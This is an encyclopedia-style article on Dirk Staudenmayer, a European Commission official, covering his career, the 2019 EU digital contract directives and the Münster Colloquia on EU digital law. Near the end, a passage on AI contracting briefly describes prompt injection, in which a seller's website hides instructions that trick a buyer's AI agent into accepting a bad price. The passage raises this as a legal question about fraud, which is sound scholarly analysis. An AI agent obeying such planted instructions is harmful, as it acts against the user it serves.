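# Dirk Staudenmayer, European Commission official and scholar of EU digital private law

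## Education, Commission career and professorship

Dirk Staudenmayer is a lawyer and an official of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), where he has worked since 1994. He headed its contract law unit for more than a decade. Since March 2023 he has headed a unit that works on the digitalisation of justice and on training for judges and other legal practitioners. The unit is part of the Directorate-General (DG) for Justice and Consumers, the Commission department responsible for civil justice and consumer law. He has also taught as an honorary professor at the University of Münster in Germany, and he publishes on European contract, consumer and IT law.

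Staudenmayer's name is linked to AI liability mainly through two books he edited with Reiner Schulze and Sebastian Lohsse, both of Münster: *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (2019) and *Liability for AI* (2023). Both are in the list of volumes in the University of Münster's *Model Contract Clauses under the Data Act* (2025), the programme of the tenth Münster Colloquium, part of a conference series on EU law and the digital economy. He led the contract law unit when the EU passed two directives on digital contracts in 2019. He was also a head of unit in DG Justice and Consumers in September 2022, when the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a law on compensation for harm involving AI that it later withdrew. Neither the proposal nor the two directives carry any official's name, so separating his own work from the Commission's takes some care.

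### Studies and first posts

Staudenmayer studied law in Germany and France and took his doctorate at the University of Bonn *magna cum laude*, the second-highest grade on the usual German scale, according to *Dirk Staudenmayer*, a biography on the website of Principles for Data Economy, a joint project of the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute. *Digitalisation of Justice* (2025), an announcement by Bonn's Zentrum für Europäisches Wirtschaftsrecht of a lecture he gave there, dates the doctorate to 2001 and gives its subject as EU competition law. By then he had been at the Commission for about seven years, although the biography mentions the doctorate before his Commission posts.

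His earlier posts included assistant to a Director-General, the official who heads a DG, and head of the unit for financial services and redress in what was then DG Health and Consumers. Redress here means the ways a consumer with a complaint can get compensation or settle a dispute. His published biographies give no dates for either post.

He was already writing about contract law in these years. *The Commission Communication on European Contract Law and the Future Prospects* (2002), an article in a British comparative law journal, cites his 2000 essay calling the EU directive on the sale of consumer goods a milestone in European private law, and his 2001 essay on the prospects of European contract law. It also cites a 1999 book on European integration that he wrote with three others.

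### The contract law papers of 2001 to 2003

On 11 July 2001 the Commission adopted a communication on European contract law. The Commission consulted on whether differences between national contract laws made cross-border business harder, and whether the EU's own piecemeal rules also caused trouble. Withdrawal periods illustrate the second problem. At the time, consumers had at least seven days to withdraw from a doorstep contract under one directive, at least seven working days for a distance contract under another, and ten days for a timeshare contract under a third. A timeshare sold away from the seller's business premises could fall under two of these directives at once.

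Staudenmayer has no documented role in the 2001 paper. The Commission published its successor, an action plan on contract law, in February 2003. He chaired the inter-services working group that prepared the plan, according to a note to *A more coherent European contract law*, which he wrote for the Law Society Gazette that spring. Such a group brings together officials from the DGs with an interest in a file. The chair coordinates their work, so the role does not make Staudenmayer the plan's author.

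The plan had three measures. First, the Commission would pay for research towards a "common frame of reference", a shared set of rules and terms for matters such as the conclusion and validity of contracts, performance and remedies. The researchers were to draw on national law and court decisions as well as existing EU law, and Staudenmayer expected the work to last until at least 2007 or 2008. Second, the Commission would help trade bodies and others share standard contract terms for use across Europe, through a website that could be running within a year. Third, the Commission promised only to think further about an "optional instrument", a body of contract rules that businesses, and perhaps consumers, could use for a cross-border contract instead of the law of one country. The plan left open whether the parties would have to opt in or opt out, and whether the rules would cover only contracts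 in general or also particular types, such as sales.

None of this amounted to a European code of private law. The European Parliament's *European contract law* (2003), a summary of the plan, records the Commission's conclusion that it did not need to abandon its sector-by-sector approach. Staudenmayer likewise told British solicitors that the aim was "not the creation of a European civil code". His article carries a notice that it expresses only his personal opinion, but it mostly explains the Commission's plan and does not depart from the official line. He comes closest to a view of his own near the end, where he argues that an optional instrument's success would depend on whether practising lawyers and businesses accepted it, that it would therefore need high quality and plenty of time for discussion, and that the process needed the experience of the common law countries.

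In 2011 the Commission revived the optional instrument as a proposal for a Common European Sales Law, a set of sales rules that the parties to a cross-border contract could choose. The proposal never became law. Staudenmayer introduced a symposium on it in Würzburg on 20 January 2012, according to Conflict of Laws' *Symposium on the Proposed Common European Sales Law*, which lists his affiliation only as the Commission's justice department.

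### Head of the contract law unit

His published biographies do not give the year he took over the contract law unit. The earliest dated record of him in the post is EU Agenda's *A Common European Sales Law (CESL) for e-commerce* (2013), the listing for a conference in Trier on 12 and 13 September 2013, where he was a speaker. He must have been in charge by early 2013, because he left in March 2023 and the Zentrum für Europäisches Wirtschaftsrecht puts his time as head at over a decade.

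A head of unit leads a team of officials who specialise in one field of policy. The team collects evidence, consults interested parties, drafts texts and answers questions about existing law. Its head assigns and checks that work, defends it to superiors and often speaks for the Commission in negotiations and at conferences. The head has real influence over detail, but in DG Justice and Consumers normally answers to a director, who answers to a deputy Director-General or the Director-General. The department as a whole works for a member of the Commission, who is a politician. Heads of unit are managers, and Commission staff with management functions must publish information on their meetings with interest representatives, according to the European Commission's *Justice and Consumers* page.

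### How a Commission proposal becomes a directive

In most fields only the Commission can propose an EU law. The responsible unit usually begins with a public consultation and an impact assessment, a study that compares the likely costs and benefits of several options, including doing nothing. It then drafts a text. Other DGs and the Commission's Legal Service comment and can insist on changes. Finally the commissioners, one from each member state, adopt the proposal collectively. Because so many people contribute to the text, an outsider cannot reliably tell who wrote which sentence.

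The proposal then goes to the elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Each works out its own amendments, and their negotiators usually meet with the Commission to find a compromise. The law passes only if Parliament and the Council adopt the same text, which may differ a good deal from the Commission's proposal. The Commission can withdraw a proposal before the Council has acted on it.

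If the law is a directive, each member state must then write the results it requires into national law by a deadline, often about two years away. A regulation applies directly in every member state; the Common European Sales Law would have taken that form. Communications and action plans, such as those of 2001 and 2003, are not binding and announce what the Commission is thinking of doing.

### Contract law and non-contractual liability

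Contract law and liability for accidents both belong to private law, the law between private parties, but a contractual claim rests on a promise. If someone buys a robotic lawnmower and its software cannot find the edge of the lawn, the contract and sales law entitle the buyer to a repair or replacement from the shop or, failing that, a lower price or a refund. The buyer need not show that the shop was careless. Where the law awards damages for a broken contract, it generally tries to put the buyer in the position they would have been in if the contract had been properly performed.

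If the same machine crosses into the next garden and injures a neighbour who has no contract with anyone involved, any claim must rest on non-contractual liability, or tort law, which is the duty to compensate for harm even without a contract. Under fault-based liability, the neighbour normally has to prove that somebody acted wrongly, for instance by ignoring a warning about the machine, and that this caused the injury. Strict liability applies regardless of fault. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985 makes producers strictly liable. The injured person must prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless. Compensation in tort aims to restore the position before the accident, and the neighbour can't reclaim the price of the machine because they didn't buy it.

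One event can give rise to both kinds of claim. If the seller failed to supply a software update it owed the buyer, that failure may be a breach of the sales contract and also a cause of the neighbour's injury. Digital products make such overlaps common, which helps explain how a specialist in contract law came to edit books on liability for AI.

### The change of unit in 2023

Staudenmayer left the contract law post in March 2023, but several online biographies still present it as his current job, including CERRE's *Dirk Staudenmayer*, on the website of the Brussels think tank on regulation, and the Principles for a Data Economy page. The European Union's official directory of its institutions, *Amtliches Verzeichnis der Europäischen Union* (2025), lists him in November 2025 as head of unit A.1, "digital transition and judicial training". In DG Justice and Consumers, the directory lists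 units for civil justice, company law and consumer law, but none for contract law.

Some contract work seems to have moved with him. His deputy, Ioana Mazilescu, has chaired the Commission's expert group on model contract terms for data sharing and standard clauses for cloud computing, according to the OECD speaker biography *Ioana Mazilescu*. Staudenmayer spoke about such model clauses in Münster in November 2025.

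Most of the unit's public activity, however, concerns courts and the people who work in them. On 2 June 2025 he returned to Bonn, where he had taken his doctorate, to lecture on the digitalisation of justice and developments at EU level. The Zentrum für Europäisches Wirtschaftsrecht announced the title without a summary, but slides from the year before by the unit's team leader for judicial training give an idea of the field. *Judicial training and digitalisation* (Postulski, 2024) lists the aims as more efficient, better and more accessible justice, and the means as including fully digital court procedures, more videoconferencing and extensive use of digital tools, "in particular AI".

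The Commission has since turned this into a programme for the rest of the decade. *Commission Unveils Digital Justice Package 2030*, a report in the European criminal law journal eucrim, describes a strategy of 14 measures, including a common toolbox of IT and AI applications for the justice system and wider access to legislation and case law. A second strategy, for 2025 to 2030, covers digital skills training for judges, prosecutors and court staff. Staudenmayer attended a conference on that training in Nicosia on 26 and 27 February 2026. The European Association of Judges' *EU conference "European Judicial Training"* (2026), the latest dated record of his post, identifies him as head of the unit.

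His unit was also the contact for a webinar in September 2026 on AI tools for administrative work in courts. According to the European Commission's *Conferences and events* page, which does not name him, court staff saw a Portuguese assistant that suggests procedural steps, a French tool for the initial sorting of cases, and others from Slovenia and Spain. AI is thus still part of his field, but his unit now deals with how courts can use it, whereas the books he edited cover liability for harm caused by AI.

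### The Münster professorship

In Germany, an honorary professor is usually someone whom a university appoints to teach alongside a main career elsewhere. The title does not come with a salaried chair. The programme of the Würzburg symposium in January 2012 already listed Staudenmayer as "Prof. Dr." but did not name a university. Later biographies link the title to the law faculty at Münster but do not give the date of his appointment.

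It is unclear whether he still holds a position at the University of Münster, because the university's records disagree. His entry in its research database, *Professor Dr. Dirk Staudenmayer*, gives no current affiliation and describes him as "no longer active at the university". But the programme for the colloquium of 27 and 28 November 2025 lists him under "European Commission and University of Münster", both for his opening talk and as moderator of the closing panel. The database may track only formal appointments, while the conference organisers may still be using a title he held for years. He has continued to work with Münster, and co-edited the ninth colloquium volume, *AI-Contracting*, published in 2025.

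## The 2019 directives on digital contracts

The two directives of 20 May 2019 on digital contracts are the main legislation from Staudenmayer's years as head of the contract law unit. One covers digital content and digital services, such as films, apps and social media accounts, and the other covers the sale of goods, including goods that depend on software. Both protect consumers who deal with businesses, and both grew out of the Common European Sales Law, a more ambitious plan that failed.

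### From one failed proposal to two directives

The Commission proposed a Common European Sales Law on 11 October 2011, according to the European Law Institute's *Statement on the Proposal for a Regulation* (2012). Staudenmayer edited a textbook edition of the proposal the following year. Parliament backed an amended version by 416 votes to 159, with 65 abstentions, according to the legislative database Parltrack, but the Council never adopted it. In December 2014 a new Commission listed the proposal among texts to withdraw or modify, in an annex to its *Commission Work Programme 2015* (2014). The stated reason for several other items was that no agreement was foreseeable, but for the sales law the Commission promised a modified proposal "to fully unleash the potential of e-commerce in the Digital Single Market".

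On 9 December 2015, the European Commission replaced its proposed sales law with a pair of proposals. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2015)635* (2015) describes the change of method. The sales law would have been comprehensive but optional, whereas the new proposals were compulsory but covered only a few matters. They aimed at full harmonisation, which means that member states may not offer consumers more or less protection than the rules provide. The Commission took two ideas from Parliament's amendments to the old text: limiting the sales rules to online and other distance sales, and covering digital content that consumers get in return for something other than money.

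The Commission cited surveys to justify the proposals. Among businesses that sold online but only domestically, 39% named differences between national contract laws as one of the main obstacles to cross-border sales. Only 18% of private internet users had bought online from another EU country in 2014, while 55% had bought from sellers in their own country. These figures don't measure how much more businesses would sell abroad under uniform rules.

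Negotiations took more than three years. The Council settled its position on digital content in June 2017 and Parliament in November, and the two reached an informal agreement on 22 January 2019, according to European Sources Online's *Directive (EU) 2019/770*. The sales proposal was widened to cover purchases in shops, so consumers have the same rights whether they buy a camera online or in a shop, according to the European Commission's *Digital contracts for Europe*. The Commission had also wanted sellers to bear the burden of proof for two years, but Parliament and the Council cut this to one, with an option for member states to keep two. They also ruled out ending a contract over a minor defect, which the Commission had wanted to allow.

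The 2019 Sale of Goods Directive replaced a 1999 directive on consumer sales, which Staudenmayer says he helped negotiate for the Commission. National laws implementing the 2019 directives have applied since 1 January 2022.

### Conformity and the duty to update

Both directives require conformity. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/771* (2019), the sales directive, goods must match the contract's description, the agreed features, and any special purpose that the buyer mentioned and the seller accepted. They must also meet an objective standard by being fit for the normal uses of such goods and having the durability, compatibility and security that a buyer can reasonably expect, taking advertising into account. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), the digital content directive, sets a similar two-part test.

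The objective standard prevents a trader from meeting its obligations simply by promising very little in the small print. A trader can depart from the standard only if it tells the consumer specifically which feature falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this, for example by ticking a box for that purpose.

Software inside a device could fall under either directive. The sales directive applies to "goods with digital elements", which cannot perform their functions without digital content or a digital service, if the sales contract includes that content or service. A smart watch that needs a phone app is one example, even if another company supplies the app. A game that someone later downloads to a smartphone falls under the digital content directive because it is supplied under a separate contract. In case of doubt, the law presumes that the software is part of the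 sale.

In a paper on the negotiations, the Council of the European Union (2018) called the seller's duty to provide updates one of the major innovations compared with the 1999 directive. The seller must ensure that the buyer is told about and receives the updates, including security updates, that the goods need to stay in conformity. If the contract provides for continuous digital supply, the duty generally lasts for two years from delivery, or for the whole supply period if that is longer. If the software is supplied once, the duty lasts as long as the buyer can reasonably expect. A buyer who does not install an update loses any claim for defects caused solely by its absence, provided that the seller had explained the consequences of not installing it and the installation instructions were adequate.

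### Proof and remedies

A consumer has to show that the product is faulty. Proving whether the fault was there from the start is often harder, and for a limited time the directives place that burden on the trader, who usually knows far more about the product.

| What the consumer bought | Faults for which the trader is liable | Faults for which the trader bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
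| Goods | Present at delivery and apparent within two years | Apparent within one year, or two if the member state so chooses |
| Continuous digital supply that comes with goods | Occurring or apparent within two years, or within the supply period if longer | The same period |
| Digital content supplied once | Present at supply; any national time limit must be at least two years | Apparent within one year |
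| Digital content or service supplied continuously | Occurring or apparent during the contract | The same period |

Member states may set longer liability periods for goods. For digital content, the trader does not bear the burden of proof if it shows that the consumer's equipment was incompatible and it had clearly stated the technical requirements before the contract was concluded.

A buyer of faulty goods is entitled first to repair or replacement, and to a lower price or a refund only if that fails. The buyer may choose between repair and replacement, unless one is impossible or disproportionately expensive. The seller must do this free of charge, within a reasonable time and without significant inconvenience to the buyer. If the seller refuses, or the fault is serious enough, the buyer can immediately claim a lower price or end the contract for a refund. The buyer cannot end the contract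 over a minor fault, but the seller has to prove that the fault is minor. For digital content the order is much the same, except that the trader may decide how to fix the problem, for instance with an update or a new copy. Both directives leave damages to national law.

### Personal data instead of a price

The digital content directive also protects consumers who provide personal data instead of paying money. Someone who opens a social media account is covered if the company uses their name and email address for purposes such as marketing. The directive does not apply if the company uses the data only to supply the service or to meet legal requirements. It also generally excludes companies that collect only metadata, such as browsing history, and people who only watch advertisements to get access to content. A consumer who has provided only data may end the contract even over a minor fault,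 because there is no price to reduce.

This was one of the most disputed parts of the law. The Commission had proposed to call the data "counter-performance", the legal term for what one party gives in return for the other's performance. Parliament and the Council dropped the word and added that personal data "cannot be considered as a commodity". Staudenmayer wrote in 2019, in a chapter for a book marking Reiner Schulze's seventieth birthday, that the new wording "cannot hide that in practice it is precisely like that". He argued that companies already traded in personal data, so the law should regulate those exchanges and give consumers a remedy when the service is faulty. He did not think such rules put a price on a human right.

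He also identified a gap in how the directive deals with withdrawn consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, people can withdraw their consent to the use of their data at any time, but the directive leaves each country to decide what then happens to the contract. Letting the company stop the service makes it questionable whether the consent was freely given, but otherwise the company has to keep supplying a service for which it no longer receives anything. Staudenmayer warned that different national rules could hinder cross-border business. Like his 2003 article on the contract law action plan, the chapter expresses only his personal opinion, but in it he criticises the final law much more openly.

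### A thermostat without security updates

Suppose a consumer pays a shop €200 for a smart thermostat that works only with a phone app. After a year the manufacturer stops issuing security updates, leaving a known flaw in the app unfixed.

The buyer's claim is against the shop. Because the thermostat needs the app and the app came with it, the sales directive covers both, even if the manufacturer runs the app and made the buyer accept a licence. The directive gives the buyer a direct claim against the manufacturer only if the manufacturer has offered a guarantee, although national law may allow a direct claim in other cases.

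Whether one year of updates was enough depends on the contract. If it provides for a continuous service, such as remote control through the manufacturer's servers, the shop owes the necessary updates for at least two years, so one year is clearly too short. The shop would also have to prove that the app was in conformity during that time. If the app was a one-off supply, the shop owes updates for as long as a buyer could reasonably expect them. People usually keep a thermostat for many years, so one year looks too short, but a court could take the price and the circumstances into account. The shop has a defence if the buyer expressly and separately agreed at the time of purchase to only one year of updates.

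The buyer should first ask the shop to fix the problem, and do so promptly. Some countries set a deadline for reporting faults, which must be at least two months from discovery. The shop can't write the update itself, so it has to get one from the manufacturer or replace the thermostat with a model that still receives support. Under an amendment that took effect on 31 July 2026, a repair also extends the shop's liability period once by 12 months.

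If the shop refuses, or plainly cannot help within a reasonable time, the buyer can choose between a price reduction and a refund. The reduction must match the loss in value, so if the flaw makes the thermostat worth a quarter less, the buyer gets €50 back. To get a full refund, the buyer returns the thermostat at the shop's expense. The shop could object that the fault is minor, but that would be hard to prove for an open security flaw in a device connected to someone's home. After paying the buyer, the shop can try to recover its loss from the manufacturer or another company in the supply chain, under conditions that national law sets.

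If the thermostat works fully without the app and the buyer obtained the app under a separate contract, the digital content directive applies instead, and the buyer's claim is against the app's supplier.

### First steps, and the steps he expected next

In *The Directives on Digital Contracts* (2020), an article in the European Review of Private Law, Staudenmayer called each directive a milestone, the word he had used for the 1999 directive two decades earlier. He described the pair as the "first steps" in adapting European private law to the digital economy, and considered the rules on personal data and on goods with digital elements the best examples of that adaptation.

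In the 2019 chapter he had outlined what might follow. He was concerned that businesses were becoming dependent on companies that controlled data, online marketplaces and cloud computing, though he did not think contract law needed rewriting. His example was a car whose sensors detect worn tyres. The display shows the driver an offer of two new ones for €298.99 at a garage accredited by the manufacturer. An independent garage would do the job for €248.99, but it cannot make an offer because it has no access to the sensor data.

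He therefore proposed a right of access to data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, including payment. It would apply only in sectors where the market had failed to provide access, and only to data that a business could not do without or obtain elsewhere. Trade secrets would stay protected, and nobody could use the right to compete with the data holder in the market for which the holder had collected the data.

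He also proposed a check on unfair terms in contracts between businesses when one side has much greater bargaining power. A Commission study had found that 64% of the smaller firms surveyed simply signed their cloud provider's standard terms. Staudenmayer wanted courts to be able to strike down terms that grossly deviate from good commercial practice, contrary to good faith and fair dealing, guided by lists of terms that are always unfair or presumed to be. He took the idea of the lists from the consumer rules in the failed Common European Sales Law. He argued that competition law alone would not be enough because it usually requires proof of a dominant position and its procedures are too slow for digital markets.

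The Commission had already raised both proposals in 2017, but in 2018 it chose to promote voluntary data sharing. He wrote that this fell short where companies were unwilling to share. The EU's Data Act of 2023 contains binding rules on both subjects, which confirms his forecast but doesn't show that he influenced the law.

### Too much change or too little

Scholars disagree about how far EU digital law has changed private law. *EU Digital Private Law* (Domurath and Micklitz, 2024) argues that the new rules are taking apart the existing body of EU private law and preparing the way for a new constitutional order. By contrast, Michael Stürner's *European Contract Law* (2025) calls the sales directive "little more than a cautious evolution" of its predecessor and compares EU private law as a whole to a patchwork quilt.

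The Commission answers the charge of patchwork by saying that the narrow scope was deliberate. In its 2015 memorandum, it said it would harmonise only the consumer rights that matter most for cross-border trade, and it chose directives because they interfere less with national law. Staudenmayer found that restraint understandable but conceded that it left some questions open. The thermostat example supports both views. Buyers in Portugal and Finland have the same basic right to updates and largely the same remedies, but their claims for damages or against the manufacturer depend on national law.

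The second edition of *EU Digital Law* (2025), the commentary he edits with Schulze, explains core provisions of eight EU laws article by article, with contributions from legal experts across the EU. It covers the two 2019 directives and six other laws, including the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulate online platforms. Lawyers' need for a single guide to eight separate laws lends some support to Stürner's comparison.

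## The Münster Colloquia and their books

The Münster Colloquia on EU Law and the Digital Economy are two-day conferences on how EU law should respond to digital technology. Ten took place between October 2015 and November 2025, almost all at the University of Münster. Staudenmayer has helped run the series from the start while working for the European Commission, whose proposals and laws the colloquia usually discuss.

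### How the series works

The Münster Colloquia began as a workshop on 1 and 2 October 2015 at Münster's Centre for European Private Law, which Reiner Schulze then directed. Schulze and Staudenmayer edited the papers, published as *Digital Revolution* (2016). Sebastian Lohsse, a law professor at the same centre, joined them for the second conference and has edited every volume since with them. The programmes from 2016 to 2019 list all three as organisers. Later programmes list no organisers, but all three still speak at the conferences.

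The speakers are mostly law professors. The wider audience consists of practising lawyers, EU and national policymakers and representatives of interested groups, according to the University of Münster's *Münster Colloquia on EU Law and the Digital Economy*. Registration is free. The closing panel in 2019 was to include the European consumer organisation BEUC, the German IT industry association Bitkom and the German justice ministry, according to the university's *Data as Counter-Performance* (2019). The university's *Smart Products* (2021) lists two members of the European Parliament for the closing panel, and its *Private Law and the Data Act* (2024) lists a representative of Porsche.

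Each book collects the talks as chapters, usually after a joint introduction by the editors. The books generally include the academics' papers but often omit the contributions from business. At the second colloquium, Samuel Laurinkari of eBay spoke about portability, and a lawyer from Latham & Watkins spoke about data protection in practice. Neither has a chapter in *Contracts for the Supply of Digital Content* (2017). The fifth volume, Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer's *Data as Counter-Performance* (2020), includes three statements from the panel, one of them by Bitkom's representative. It has no statement by BEUC's representative, who may not have attended or may not have written one.

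| | Date | Subject | Volume | EU proposal or law under discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 October 2015 | 3D printing, the sharing economy and the Internet of Things | *Digital Revolution* (2016) | Digital Single Market strategy, May 2015 |
| 2 | 27–28 October 2016 | Contracts for digital content | *Contracts for the Supply of Digital Content* (2017) | Proposed digital content directive, December 2015 |
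| 3 | 4–5 May 2017 | Trade in data | *Trading Data in the Digital Economy* (2017) | Commission communication on the data economy, January 2017 |
| 4 | 12–13 April 2018 | Liability for robots and in the Internet of Things | *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (2019) | Product Liability Directive of 1985; Parliament's resolution on robotics, February 2017 |
| 5 | 16–17 May 2019 | Personal data in return for digital services | *Data as Counter-Performance* (2020) | Digital content directive, signed four days after the opening |
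| 6 | 10–11 June 2021 | Smart products | *Smart Products* (2022) | Digital contracts directives; Product Liability Directive of 1985 |
| 7 | 17–18 November 2022 | Liability for AI | *Liability for AI* (2023) | Proposed AI Liability Directive and new Product Liability Directive, September 2022 |
| 8 | 11–12 January 2024 | Data access and cloud contracts | *Private Law and the Data Act* (2024) | Data Act of 2023 |
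| 9 | 9–10 January 2025 | Contracts made by or with AI | *AI-Contracting* (2026) | No EU proposal; UN model law of 2024 |
| 10 | 27–28 November 2025 | Model terms for data and cloud contracts | *Model Contract Clauses under the Data Act* (announced for August 2026) | Commission's model terms, November 2025 |

The subjects closely follow the Commission's agenda, often within months of a new text. The Data Act entered into force on the day the eighth colloquium opened, according to the publisher's description of *Private Law and the Data Act*. The sixth colloquium was due in October 2020, according to the University of Münster's *Smart Products* (2020), but took place on Zoom eight months later.

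Staudenmayer speaks in the opening session in all nine programmes from 2016 onwards, usually on the Commission's plans or the state of EU law, and moderates the closing panel in seven. In 2017, for instance, he introduced the Commission's communication on the data economy under the title "Is EU Law up to the task?", according to the University of Münster's *Trading Data in the Digital Economy* (2017). Schulze or Lohsse gives the concluding remarks.

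### Looking for gaps in a Commission proposal

The second colloquium examined the Commission's proposal for a digital content directive while Parliament and the Council were still working on it. The speakers were to analyse "whether and if so which changes and additions" the proposal needed, according to the University of Münster's *Contracts for the Supply of Digital Content* (2016). Staudenmayer and Schulze welcomed the audience, but Staudenmayer gave no talk defending the proposal. After the welcome, the president of the European Law Institute and a Münster professor gave their views of it.

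Some speakers dealt with technology that was new to contract law. Marco Loos of Amsterdam discussed contracts that machines make with each other, and Nikolas Guggenberger of Münster discussed using blockchain to conclude contracts. Others took up questions that the proposal answered only in part, such as damages. The Commission wanted suppliers to be liable for economic damage to a consumer's "digital environment", for example when a faulty app ruins other software on a laptop, but left the detailed rules to the member states. Piotr Machnikowski of Wrocław asked whether national or European law should govern damages. Sebastian Martens of Passau spoke on consequential loss, the harm that a defect causes beyond the defective thing itself.

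Parliament and the Council later removed the rule. The colloquium took place about eight months before the Council settled its position, so critics there had a real chance of being heard in Brussels, but this doesn't show that the colloquium led to any amendment.

### Contracts made by or with AI

The ninth colloquium, in January 2025, started from the Model Law on Automated Contracting by UNCITRAL, the UN body for international trade law. Countries may enact, adapt or ignore a model law. There was no Commission proposal to examine. A digital law group of the European Law Institute co-hosted the event, according to the institute's *Digital Law SIG Co-Hosts Münster Colloquia on EU Law* (2025).

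In an example from the colloquium volume, a refrigerator that orders groceries normally buys four litres of milk but one day orders forty. Contract law usually requires two parties who intend to be bound, but a refrigerator has no intentions and its owner may not know about the order. *AI-Contracting* (2026) considers solving this by treating the AI as a legal person, as the user's agent, or simply as a tool. One chapter rejects legal personality for AI and finds the developer too remote from the deal. It instead treats the operator, the person or firm that runs the system, as the contracting party, within the limits of what people could reasonably expect.

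Under the UN model law, the parties can agree in advance who is treated as placing the order. If they have not, it is the person who uses the system to place orders, so the owner of the refrigerator would normally have to pay for the milk. However, the shop could not rely on the order for forty litres if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that something was wrong.

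That last condition raises the question of what a business "knows" when software also runs its side of the deal. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case that the volume discusses, trading programs on a cryptocurrency exchange had made deals at about 250 times the market rate. The Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and held the trades binding. This test works for a program that follows fixed instructions but is harder to apply to a system that learns, because its programmer may have had no idea what it would do. Georg Borges of Saarland University took up this problem in a talk called "What does an AI system know?", in a session that also covered the information sellers must give before a contract, according to the University of Münster's *AI-Contracting* (2025).

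Consumer law poses a further difficulty because many of its protections are designed for a person looking at a screen. Online shops must label the order button to make clear that buyers will have to pay, but a software agent can place an order without seeing a button. One chapter discusses whether consumer protection should move from buttons to the interfaces through which programs communicate, and whether courts need an "average consumer" test for AI agents.

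Another topic was the right of EU consumers to withdraw from an online purchase, generally within 14 days and without giving a reason. This right would be an easy way out of many unwanted AI orders, but it does not apply to food that spoils quickly, so the refrigerator's owner would have to argue that the order was a mistake. Thomas Rüfner of Trier examined such defects of consent, and the volume extends the problem to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. If a seller's website tricks a buyer's AI into accepting a bad price, it is unclear whether the old rules on fraud apply, because the seller has deceived a machine and perhaps no human.

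Staudenmayer moderated the closing panel on whether the EU should implement the model law. The panel included BEUC for consumers, SMEunited for small businesses, and Ecommerce Europe and the German retail federation HDE for traders. Their answers are not in the volume, although the editors' introduction ends with a section on what should follow the model law. The Münster programme for November 2025 listed the book's year as 2025, but a bookseller's entry for Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer's *AI-Contracting* (2026) gives the publication date as 19 March 2026.

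### Model terms under the Data Act

The tenth colloquium was closer to Staudenmayer's current work. The Data Act entitles users of connected products to the data those products generate. For example, a farmer can ask the manufacturer of a smart tractor for the tractor's data, or have the data sent to an independent repair shop, and each of these steps needs a contract. Article 41 of the act requires the Commission to develop non-binding model terms for such contracts and standard clauses for cloud computing. A group of experts appointed by the Commission drafted them, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz. Staudenmayer's deputy chaired this group.

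The Commission's text is dated 24 November 2025, three days before the colloquium opened. In it, the European Commission (2025) warned that unfair terms could make access to data "economically prohibitive". The model terms take account of the Data Act's check on unfair terms between businesses, the kind of check Staudenmayer had called for in 2019. The cloud clauses are modules that a provider can add to its own contract together or individually, according to *standard contractual clauses (SCCs)*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

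According to the University of Münster programme, one purpose of the clauses was to show businesses how "the legislator envisaged the Data Act to apply in practice". Neither Parliament nor the Council adopted the text, so this is a large claim. Friedrich Graf von Westphalen, a German lawyer, tested some of the terms against his country's law on standard contract terms, which allows courts to strike down unfair terms even in contracts between businesses. A company that copies the Commission's wording has no guarantee that a German court will uphold it.

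Hans Schulte-Nölke of Osnabrück presented a set of terms that competes with the Commission's, issued by the German agriculture ministry for smart farm machinery. Andreas Sattler of Munich asked whether the act's rules on changing cloud provider make switching possible at all. Staudenmayer moderated the closing panel, which included von Westphalen, Christiane Wendehorst of Vienna, the Belgian business association Beltug and the French telecoms regulator Arcep. The programme lists no manufacturer or consumer organisation on the panel. The tenth University of Münster volume was announced for publication around 31 August 2026.

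### An official among his institution's critics

Both the Commission and the scholars can gain from this arrangement. Gerd Billen, a state secretary in the German justice ministry, opened the 2015 workshop by saying he suspected the Commission was already hard at work on its proposals. He hoped the conference would produce ideas that "might facilitate the Commission's work". The proposals on digital contracts followed about ten weeks later. The scholars get an early chance to question an official who knows the file. The organisers advertised the tenth colloquium as the first opportunity to analyse the model terms in detail.

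But Staudenmayer, a Commission official, helps to organise the conference, speaks first, chairs the last debate and co-edits the book. The programmes give some reason to ask whether organisers with no tie to the Commission would have invited harsher critics, or spent more time on whether the EU needed to legislate at all. In 2016 the stated aim was to find out what the proposal lacked. The 2024 programme called the Data Act "a major milestone", and parts of it "major deliverables", before anyone had given a talk. The title of Staudenmayer's speech also included the word "milestone".

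Scholars at the colloquia have also sometimes assessed rules they had influenced. Wendehorst, for example, wrote a chapter for the first volume and appears in seven of the nine later programmes. At the ninth colloquium she discussed her own principles for AI in contracting, and UNCITRAL has drawn significantly on her work, according to the University of Vienna's *Christiane Wendehorst as a speaker at the 9th Münster Colloquium* (2025).

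A note to the introduction of the first volume gives Staudenmayer's Commission post and says that the text expresses only a personal opinion and does not bind the Commission. The same notice is in the fifth volume and in Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (2019). It covers only the opinions in the introduction, not the choice of speakers. The editors write these introductions together, so a reader can't attribute a particular sentence to Staudenmayer. In the fifth volume they concluded that under the digital content directive "personal data is regarded as payment". That was close to the Commission's original wording, which Parliament and the Council had rejected.

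The critical contributions are better evidence of independence than the disclaimer. Two speakers from 2016 kept criticising the digital content directive after it became law. Hugh Beale's *Digital Content Directive And Rules For Contracts On Continuous Supply* (2021) examined gaps in the legislation from consumers' and then traders' point of view. Gerald Spindler's *Digital Content Directive And Copyright-related Aspects* examined whether common copyright restrictions, such as licences that allow only a small circle of people to use a file, match what a consumer can reasonably expect. He had spoken on copyright in Münster when the directive was only a proposal, and he still called its relationship with copyright principles "difficult".

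## From contract law to liability for AI

The directives on digital contracts settle what a trader owes its customer, but a faulty product can also harm people who never bought it. By 2018 Staudenmayer and his Münster colleagues had begun to study who should compensate these people. They did so because, as Lohsse and colleagues explained in the introduction to their 2019 book, EU legislators had concentrated on contracts and data protection, while AI also created risks that fell under non-contractual liability, the other classic core of private law.

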